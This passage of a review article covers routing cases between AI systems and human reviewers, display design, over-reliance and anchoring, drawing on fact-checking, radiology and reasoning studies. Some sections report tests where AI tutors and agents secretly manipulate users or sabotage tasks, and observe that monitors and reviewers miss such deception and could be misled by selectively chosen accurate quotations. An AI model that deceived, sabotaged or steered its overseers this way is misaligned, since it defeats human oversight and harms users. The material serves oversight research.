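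The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but sensitivity can rise without a matching fall in interval cancers. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, while the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 versus 93). Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening round, so finding them early may help, and others might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found that the extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, with no increase in the lowest-grade form of non-invasive cancer. This makes harmless findings a less likely explanation for most of the increase, but follow-up over later rounds would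 be a better test.

The trial cannot show how much of these results came from routing. Radiologists in the AI-supported group could also see the risk score as they read. At scores of 8 and above, the program marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to turn on only after reading the image themselves. They were also told to recall the 1% of examinations with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Routing alone removed the second reader from most of the images, which is unlikely to increase the number of cancers found. The scores, marks and instructions therefore probably produced the gain, and may also have made up for some cancers that the missing reader would have caught. Separating these effects would require a trial with one group using routing alone and another using marks alone.

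Studies with other designs offer some indirect evidence. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study without routing, in which two radiologists read every image with AI support. Detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women, a similar gain to MASAI's in the same age group. But the study compared these women with earlier patients instead of a randomised group, and recalls rose too. In two studies that mainly used AI to flag extra cases for discussion, detection rose by only 4–5%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against pooling MASAI with such trials because they addressed different questions.

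The Swedish researchers deliberately showed radiologists the risk score to create what they called a "beneficial bias", making them slower to raise an alarm on low-risk images and more alert on high-risk ones. The danger is that a cancer with a low score will be missed, because the only radiologist reading the image has just seen a score suggesting it is probably fine. Radiologists detected fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, in the AI-supported group than in the comparison group (31 against 40), but chance could easily explain the difference. They also still used their own judgment, recalling only 38.9% of the examinations with the top 1% of risk scores.

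The trial took place in one part of Sweden, with one brand of software and 16 radiologists, nearly all of them experienced. The researchers also suspect the radiologists improved with practice. Detection was about 20% higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29% higher over the whole trial.

### When the AI is much better than the reviewers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing under harder conditions. The reviewers were members of the public, the AI was usually better than they were, and nobody checked the AI's answers on questions that weren't sent to a person. The questions covered specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deception by AI systems. In the closest earlier work, a 2025 study by Jain and colleagues, routing with well-chosen assistance outperformed both people and AI on fact-checking.

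The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. It answered each question 20 times, stating its confidence each time, and the researchers used its most common answer. About 420 people recruited online answered without the AI's help, and their majority answer counted as the human answer. The researchers used 634 questions to calibrate both sides' confidence and choose the routing thresholds, and another 952 to test the result. In the simplest version, the AI's answer stood if its confidence was above the threshold. Other versions also took the people's confidence into account.

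Xu and colleagues sorted the 952 test questions by who got them right.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 390 | 85 |
| **People wrong** | 266 | 211 |

Of the 952 questions, the AI alone got 656 right (68.9%) and the people got 475 right (49.9%). Perfect routing would have added the 85 questions in the top right corner, which only the people got right, and reached 77.8%. The best routing rule got 660 right (69.3%), four more than the AI alone, which is 4.7% of the available gain.

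The rule sent people only 9 of the 85 questions it should have. Since the net gain was four questions, it must also have sent them five that the AI had answered correctly and people got wrong. Even that gain may be luck, because a study this size had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.4 points.

People and the AI tended to get the same questions wrong, which explains part of this result. People were right on 59% of the questions that the AI got right, but on only 29% of those it got wrong. This overlap may be higher than usual because participants were allowed to consult other AI tools, as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Experts might also have done better on the specialist questions.

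The AI's confidence did not single out the questions where handing over to a person would help. Its average calibrated confidence was 0.81 where both sides were right, 0.77 where only the AI was right, 0.65 where only the people were right and 0.52 where both were wrong. A low threshold therefore sends people many questions that neither side can answer. Raising it far enough to include the 85 questions that only the people got right also brings in some of the 266 that only the AI got right. Even the best threshold for these questions, chosen with hindsight, would have reached only 69.5%.

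This failure follows from the routing rule. When the AI has a 65% chance of answering a question correctly and an unknown member of the public has about a 50% chance, keeping the AI's answer is the right decision. Finding the exceptions requires a sign that people do well on that particular question, which the AI's confidence does not provide. Adding the people's own confidence did not raise the limit either.

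On the deception questions, the AI's confidence did not help identify which of its answers were wrong. The researchers measured discrimination with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The best measure of confidence scored 0.81 on a mixed set of questions, but all 39 measures scored about 0.5 on deception. Better calibration cannot fix this, because it changes the confidence values without revealing which answers are wrong. The paper is inconsistent about one of the deception tests, describing the AI as overconfident in one place and underconfident in another.

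Deception questions were also where people could help most. They made up 19% of the test but 33% (28 of 85) of the questions that only people got right, and routing captured none of that gain. In Hidden Agenda, a test where an AI tutor secretly tries to make a student do something unsafe, people noticed when the tutor was steering the conversation towards someone's email address, while GPT-5-mini noticed disguised links. In SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does an office task while secretly sabotaging it, people caught behaviour that resembled everyday fraud, while GPT-5-mini caught wrong amounts buried in routine work.

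These differences suggest routing cases by the kind of threat instead of by confidence, for example by sending suspected manipulation to a person and suspicious links to the AI. The researchers found the patterns by reading a small number of cases afterwards, so someone would have to test them on new cases. Routing by threat would also be harder, because the system has to recognise the kind of threat before anyone has established that there is one.

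The researchers also tried helping people with the questions the AI was least confident about. On 122 such test questions, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and individual people 28.4%. New participants who saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, were right 38.3% of the time.

Most of the improvement came from questions the AI got right, where people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which was not a significant change. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct. When this assistance was combined with routing, accuracy over all 952 questions was 69.3%, the same as with routing alone.

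Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, though most people got these questions wrong without the suggestions too. Better evidence of over-reliance comes from 15 questions where both suggestions were wrong and the majority was right without them but wrong after seeing them. Some of these questions were tedious to work through, and people seem to have been tempted to accept a suggestion instead. On another 18 questions, the majority got the right answer despite seeing two wrong suggestions.

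**Splitting questions into subtasks.** The last method routed parts of each question separately. GPT-5-mini split the question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered each one. People also answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 0.8, and GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one. This helped when a question required a chain of separate look-ups. On one fact-finding test, accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for people alone and 30% for the AI alone, though the test used only 20 questions.

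The system got all 17 test questions on deception wrong, while guessing would have got about half of them right. It failed because of how GPT-5-mini split up the conversations. In one, a tutor was trying to make a student click a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks about gardening, such as removing weeds and keeping cats away. In another, an agent was secretly moving money to an unauthorised account, and GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. It was confident about all 14, so none went to a person. Neither set of subtasks included checking whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

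The researchers propose instructing the AI to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, such as whether each step fits its stated goal. They also suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. They have not yet tested either idea.

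## Choosing what the AI shows the reviewer

When a case goes to a human reviewer, the system's designer has to decide how much of the AI's work to show. A fact-checking system from Google DeepMind produces most of the material a designer could choose from. To check a sentence saying that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, it splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web, copies out the most relevant passages, explains what they imply for each claim, and gives a verdict with a confidence score. The designer can show the reviewer all of this, any part of it, or two reports that argue for opposite verdicts.

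| What the reviewer sees | What it should do when the AI is right | What it should do when the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Save the reviewer some searching | Leave the reviewer free to reach another answer |
| Quoted evidence | Put the deciding fact in front of the reviewer | Let the reviewer notice that the passages don't support the claim |
| Reasoning | Show how the facts lead to the answer | Expose the faulty step |
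| Verdict | Correct a reviewer who was about to make a mistake | Make a reviewer who disagrees look again |
| Confidence score | Encourage the reviewer to accept the verdict | Warn the reviewer to check it |
| Two opposed arguments | Let the better argument win | Stop the wrong answer from going unchallenged |

In the strawberry example, one quoted passage gives 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g of fruit, and another puts an adult's daily need at 40 mg. A reviewer can compare the two numbers without knowing what the AI concluded, whereas the verdict "accurate" alone would give them nothing to compare. They still depend on the AI to have picked fair sources.

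People may not use these displays as the designer hopes, and an average score can hide over-reliance, as Bridgers (2024) explained in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the DeepMind research. A useful experiment therefore reports accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

### Routing 280 sentences to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the fullest test of these displays. The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on skilled raters' fact-checks. It checked every sentence 50 times, and a program threw out the badly formatted reports. The most common verdict among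 the remaining reports became the AI's answer, and the share of those reports that agreed with it became the AI's confidence.

In the first round, 475 people, recruited online and not selected for fact-checking skill, judged the sentences unaided. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the people's majority judgment was right on 80.6%. (An appendix to the paper gives 84.7% for the people.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Xu and colleagues looked for this advantage in their reviewers but mostly did not find it.

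Routing the 280 sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI would produce about 30 more correct decisions than using the AI alone. The AI got about 1,682 of the 1,918 sentences right, including about 169 of the 280, so it was right on about 1,513 of the other 1,638, or 92.4%. People would get about 200 of the 280 right, bringing the total to about 1,713, or 89.3% of all the sentences.

The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. A threshold chosen this way tends to do a little worse on new cases. Most thresholds below 74% also gave some improvement, so the result doesn't depend on using exactly 62%.

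### Ten ways of presenting the same work

In the second round, Jain and colleagues compared ten separate groups, with an average of 72 people in each. One group worked unaided. Another saw only the AI's search results, and a third saw those results plus the passages the AI had selected as evidence. Six groups saw different mixes of reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two opposing reports. Every display included a warning that the information could be misleading.

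The table gives the average accuracy of individuals on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The 45% is an approximate figure derived from the other two in that row, and the paper doesn't state it directly.

| Display | All 280 | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
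| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed reports | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Quoted evidence was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy. It helped people when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict helped them more when the AI was right but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. People who saw the whole report and the AI's confidence score got 84% right when the AI was right, but they too did significantly worse than the unaided group when it was wrong.

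Three displays caused significant over-reliance: a verdict with evidence and reasoning, a verdict with a confidence score, and a verdict with all of these. A verdict alone, and reasoning without a verdict, also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but these drops were not statistically significant. They were too close to the significance threshold to show that either display is safe.

The opposed reports neither helped nor harmed people much, which may mean that people ignored them. They contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides. An improved version of this method, a short form of debate, might work better.

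The finding about evidence needs some caution too. The researchers compared nine displays with one unaided group, and the overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023. If no display had any effect, at least one would still look this different from the unaided group about one time in five. Evidence did significantly better than only two of the other eight displays, the opposed reports and the verdict with a confidence score. The separate result for cases where the AI was right is stronger (p = 0.009).

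The researchers also sorted the cases by the AI's final verdict, even for people who never saw that verdict. An AI can draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence, and a person who sees only the evidence doesn't see that mistake. The experiment therefore shows that evidence does little harm when the AI's conclusion is wrong, but not what happens when the AI picks misleading passages.

Every display also slowed people down, with search results and quoted evidence among those that slowed them most. An organisation that adds evidence has to account for the extra review time before it decides how many cases to send to people.

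### When a verdict might be worth showing

The AI was right on only 60.5% of the 280 sentences, which puts any display that includes its verdict at a disadvantage. The second-round rates suggest roughly how accurate reviewers would be if the AI were right more often on the cases they see. With evidence alone, people were right on 79.3% of the cases the AI got right and 64.0% of those it got wrong. With the evidence, reasoning and verdict, the rates were 86% and about 45%.

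| Share of cases the AI gets right | Person with evidence | Person with evidence, reasoning and verdict | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 70% | 60% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 76% | 75% |
| 90% | 78% | 82% | 90% |

On these figures, showing the reviewer the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as the evidence works best only when the AI is right in about 74% to 76% of cases. Below that range, reviewers do better with the evidence alone, and above it, letting the AI decide alone would produce fewer errors. Showing the verdict is therefore rarely the best option, because an AI accurate enough to help reviewers this way is usually accurate enough to decide without them.

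The calculation assumes that people's rates stay the same as the cases change. They probably wouldn't, since sentences that are easier for the AI are likely to be easier for people too. But the calculation agrees with the results of a later round, in which Jain and colleagues combined displays by confidence. For example, people got the evidence on the least certain sentences and the whole report on the middling ones, and the AI decided the rest. This was no more accurate than using one display throughout.

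If an organisation has to keep a human reviewer, for legal reasons or for accountability, on cases where the AI is much better than the reviewer, it would do better to show the reviewer the AI's verdict. However, it should expect the reviewer to follow most of the AI's mistakes.

### Whether evidence or practice raised the score

Jain and colleagues then gave the evidence display to more people to combine several judgements on each sentence. The majority judgement was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, compared with 71.3% for the unaided majority in the first round. Routing with these reviewers was right on 91.3% of all the sentences, two percentage points better than routing with unaided people and 3.6 percentage points better than the AI alone.

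Those two extra points may have come from the evidence, from the reviewers' experience, or from both. This experiment was open to everyone who had taken part in the earlier ones, so some of the reviewers had already practised the task. Because both the display and the reviewers' experience had changed since the first round, comparing the two rounds can't separate their effects.

In a third round, with about 471 people in each of four groups, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 hard sentences, they were right on 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second round. The paper attributes the improvement to experience with the task, including similar work for other teams, though weaker reviewers may also have stopped taking part.

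| Who decides the low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Nobody (AI decides everything) | 87.7% |
| First round, unaided | 89.3% |
| Follow-up, with evidence | 91.3% |
| Third round, unaided | 90.3% |
| Third round, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Third round, with evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Third round, with all of these and confidence | 88.9% |

Practised people achieved half of the two-point gain without any assistance, and evidence added only 0.2 points for them. This doesn't prove that the other point was luck. The third round had only about 3.6 judgements per sentence, compared with 5.5 in the first, and a majority of fewer people is usually less accurate. People could also join more than one of the third-round groups.

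The second round is a better test of showing reviewers evidence, because it compared separate groups over the same period. In that round, evidence raised individual accuracy by 6 points among people with less practice. It probably helps newer reviewers, but it hasn't been shown to help experienced ones. The 91.3% result is a good reason to think that people and an AI together can outperform the AI alone on this task, but it doesn't reliably show how much the display contributed.

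Showing practised people the whole report with a verdict and confidence lowered their individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This is unsurprising because the AI was right on only 60.5% of those sentences, and a person who is right on 74% loses more accuracy by deferring to it than a person who is right on 67%.

Most safety-critical reviewers are more like the practised group. A hospital could therefore test a display on new staff, find that it works, and keep using it after it has begun to make the same staff perform worse once they are practised.

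### Explanations and the cost of checking them

The over-reliance in these experiments fits an older finding from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). In that study, 1,626 people signed up for one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Earlier studies had mostly used an AI that was far better than its users, so an explanation could raise the pair's score merely by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

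On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's verdict and confidence score were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, for instance, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI 84%, and people with the AI 89%. Adding an explanation, which highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, did not change accuracy significantly (88%). On the beer reviews and the logic questions, the explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person had the same overall result, so the poor quality of the AI's explanations is unlikely to be the main reason explanations didn't improve overall accuracy.

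Book reviews were an exception, since explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could already spot the AI's mistakes, and may have learned to rely on it less because the mistakes were obvious.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the words that supported each answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as intended, but they were no more accurate overall.

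Routing is one likely reason that showing a verdict with a confidence score worked well in Bansal's study but caused over-reliance in the DeepMind experiments. Bansal's participants saw cases across the whole range of confidence, so they could use a low score to decide which ones to check. In the DeepMind experiments, routing had already used the scores to remove the confident cases. The AI's confidence on the remaining 280 sentences ran only from 50% to 62%, so the scores gave reviewers very little help in telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

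People may also have a sensible reason for accepting explanations without checking them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that a reviewer weighs the effort of checking against the likely benefit. Suppose the AI is wrong in one case out of ten. If each check takes ten minutes, the reviewer spends 100 minutes for every mistake they find. If each check takes one minute, they spend ten. An explanation that takes as long to check as the task takes to do saves the reviewer no time, so they either do the task alone or accept the AI's answer.

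Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies to test whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI. The 731 participants had to find the way out of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who saw an explanation followed wrong advice as often as people who saw only the answer. On harder mazes, where solving the maze alone took much more effort but checking the explanation did not, explanations reduced over-reliance. They reduced it more when they were easier to follow. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

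This suggests why quoted evidence can work better than reasoning. A reviewer can compare 58.8 mg with 40 mg in a few seconds, but checking an argument about those numbers means reading the argument and then going back to the numbers. A maze is a favourable test, though, because anyone can trace a path to see whether it leads out. Few explanations in medicine or security can be checked so conclusively.

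Money also had a weaker effect on fact-checkers than on people solving mazes. Jain and colleagues offered some groups a bonus worth an hour's pay for being right on at least 80% of their sentences. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided people scored 67.1% with the bonus and 61.4% without it, but people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict over-relied on it just as much with the bonus as without. Among those offered the bonus, the group shown evidence was only 3.5 points ahead of the unaided group, which was not a significant difference. Reviewers may therefore try harder and still be misled, perhaps because flaws in a plausible argument about a sentence are harder to spot than a bad route through a maze.

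### Explanations for radiologists

Members of the public who check facts for an hour may not know enough to find the flaw in an argument, but experts might. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 radiologists in the United States. Each diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The last column of the table shows how often radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong. It shows a range where the rate depended on whether the AI's explanation was also wrong.

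| What the AI showed | Radiologists | AI's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% interval) | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (-1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses, ranked, with short reasons | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 (-4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

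Step-by-step reasoning gave the best results, which looks like the opposite of the DeepMind finding. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the AI's mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with either one. They accepted correct advice more often with the reasoning (91–94% of the time) than with the single diagnosis (81–90%).

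The AI was also more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning, so the radiologists in that group had better advice. The researchers tried to account for this in two ways. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the AI was right. The advantage disappeared when they included only patients on whom the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, but this also removed the patients for whom the format might have mattered most.

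The AI was wrong on only four patients in the step-by-step group, five in the single-diagnosis group and seven in the ranked-list group. Rates based on so few patients could change a lot with different cases. The AI alone did better than every group of radiologists, so even the best format achieved augmentation but not complementarity.

Every format in this experiment included a diagnosis, so the experiment didn't test whether radiologists would do better with findings but no diagnosis, the nearest equivalent to the evidence display. The results do suggest that showing the AI's reasoning is less dangerous for experts, at least when the AI is right on most of the cases they see.

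The ranked list did poorly even though offering alternatives seems like a natural way to keep people's minds open. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop considering diagnoses that are not on it. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem with their two-answer display, as people tended to settle on the first suggestion.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) shuffled the suggestions to prevent this. People saw up to three possible answers, with short reasons but no confidence scores. The full set of 3,957 questions covered tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive AI behaviour. People still had trouble finding the right suggestion. On one deception test, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

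Of all the questions the AI got wrong, the majority of three people was right on 36.7% without the AI's suggestions and 20.6% with them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people did better on the questions the AI got right. On a set of detailed unsafe plans, people correctly judged 89.7% without the suggestions and 81.2% with them. Shi and colleagues ran the groups as separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change. The suggestions also came from an AI without web search, which probably made them worse on factual questions.

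### A rule for choosing the display

As a starting point, the evidence supports showing reviewers material they can check faster than they could do the case from scratch, and leaving out the AI's verdict on cases sent to them because its confidence was low. The verdict is most often wrong on those cases, and a confidence score adds little because they were all selected for low confidence. Step-by-step reasoning is worth trying with reviewers who know the subject well enough to reject a bad step. A confidence score is more useful when reviewers see every case and the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

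This rule is easiest to follow when the AI has sources to quote. A circle around a shadow on a mammogram shows the radiologist the evidence, but it also conveys a judgment that the shadow looks suspicious. In a conversation where an AI may be deceiving someone, there may be no outside source, and the reviewer will overlook whatever the system fails to select as suspicious. The DeepMind program confirmed that every quotation matched its source word for word. It could not confirm that the AI had quoted the passages that mattered, so an AI could deliberately mislead its reviewers with accurate quotations.

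The rule also depends heavily on one set of experiments, which used paid online reviewers, short factual sentences and an AI from 2024. Shi and colleagues call showing evidence without a verdict a promising approach to safety tasks, but they did not test it. Their routing results were worse than DeepMind's. Across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of assistance, even the best routing policy for each combination averaged 0.3 points below the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

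An organisation should therefore test the evidence display first. The test needs an unaided group for comparison, and enough cases where the AI is wrong to show whether the display makes reviewers worse on them. The organisation should repeat the test after its reviewers have had some months of practice, because the DeepMind reviewers stopped benefiting from the evidence at that point.

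## Getting reviewers to think before they see the AI's answer

Designers have to decide when to show reviewers the AI's answer, as well as what to show them. The order can matter because the first answer people see tends to pull their later judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Two radiologists with the same image and the same verdict from the software may therefore reach different conclusions if one looks at the image first and the other looks at the verdict first.

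### Telling anchoring from reasoned trust

Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that a number can pull people's estimates towards it even when it has nothing to do with the question. An AI's answer does have something to do with the question, so moving towards it may be perfectly sensible. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a common way to measure how far people move:

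weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, sees the AI's estimate of 40%, and settles on 30%. The weight is 0.5, because the pathologist moved halfway towards the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners judging cancer risk moved 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate.

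Neither figure shows whether people moved too far, because that depends on how large the person's and the AI's errors usually are. If the errors are independent and unbiased, a pathologist who is typically off by 10 points should give an AI that is typically off by 5 points a weight of 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8. The weight falls to 0.2 if the pathologist is typically off by 5 points and the AI by 10.

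Reasoned trust in an AI depends on evidence about whether it is right, such as its record on similar images. Anchoring persists even without such evidence, and it depends on whether the reviewer or the AI answers first. A hospital can therefore test for anchoring by giving reviewers the same cases and randomly assigning them to see the AI's answer either before or after they record their own.

### Wrong advice in radiology and pathology

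*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known experiment on wrong AI advice in mammography. In it, 27 radiologists graded mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had simulated this advice, and it was wrong for 12 of 40 images. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct grade about 80% of the time when the advice was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

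Without unaided grades for the same images, these differences combine the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice, so they don't measure over-reliance directly. The advice was also wrong 30% of the time, which makes it hard to compare with a hospital's software. Radiologists might learn to distrust software that failed so often, or they might follow its mistakes more readily if it failed only once a month.

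A smaller 2025 experiment did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers judged these scans unremarkable 63% of the time without the AI and only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on 30 readings. This isn't enough to conclude that experts are immune, since wrong advice seemed to affect even the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment.

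Rosbach and colleagues tested whether time pressure makes the problem worse. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. In each round, half the images had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall. But in about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI. The AI's estimate influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one did.

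Under time pressure, these reversals were no more frequent, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth, and experts gave the AI more weight. Experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on it less. Some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency. Nobody estimated the images twice without the AI, and the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% cut-off, so a change from 27% to 24% could count as a reversal.

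### Physicians and faulty language-model advice

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a way to estimate what physicians would have decided without the AI. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly chosen set of consultations, the doctor saw suggestions from an assistant built on language models. In the rest, the assistant ran in the background without showing the doctor its suggestions.

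When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who did not see it gave that diagnosis 38.8% of the time, so most of the shared errors would probably have happened anyway. The 17-point gap could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for the odds ratio (0.89 to 5.19) includes 1, which means no effect.

The assistant also helped doctors, whose top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. But the researchers chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from using other diagnostic aids, and at least one author was from Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. The assistant's suggestions stayed on the screen throughout the consultation, so doctors had no time set aside to form their own view without them.

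Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to keep its mistakes from misleading them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which a language model's mistakes still misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested how readily people take over a chatbot's answer to a reasoning problem. Its three experiments had 1,372 participants and used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

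Participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and on those they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong.

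Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a defined task to a tool such as a calculator but stays in charge of the reasoning. They accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI is better than the person.

However, their experiments recorded people's answers, not how hard they thought about them. Someone who checked the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered. Many people would also have given the tempting answer on their own, since those without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 79.8%, though it includes puzzles where people never consulted the chatbot.

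In another of the experiments, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and immediately learned whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who got neither rewards nor feedback. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an article from the researchers' business school, presents this as the more optimistic finding.

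It looks less optimistic beside the results for people working alone. Each participant also solved one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

Rewards and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, but there is no sign that they reduced the damage from a wrong answer. One puzzle per person gives only a rough baseline, and Shaw and Nave did not test rewards and feedback separately.

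They also tried a time limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. People followed the AI's wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). But when they rejected a wrong answer, those with the limit were more likely to replace it with another wrong one. Reviewers who notice that an AI may be wrong also need time to work out the right answer.

### Four ways to make people think first

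The chatbot in those experiments appeared only when people asked for it, so making reviewers request the AI's answer does not guarantee that they think before they see it. Requiring a request is one of several steps meant to make people think first, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions, and any of these steps can become a formality.

| Step | What the reviewer has to do | How it can fail |
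|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement first | Enter an answer before the AI's appears | The reviewer enters anything to unlock the AI's answer |
| Delay | Spend a fixed time with the case alone | The reviewer spends the time on something else |
| Show on request | Ask for the AI's answer | The reviewer asks every time |
| Ask for reasons | State what in the case supports the decision | The reviewer copies the AI's reasons |

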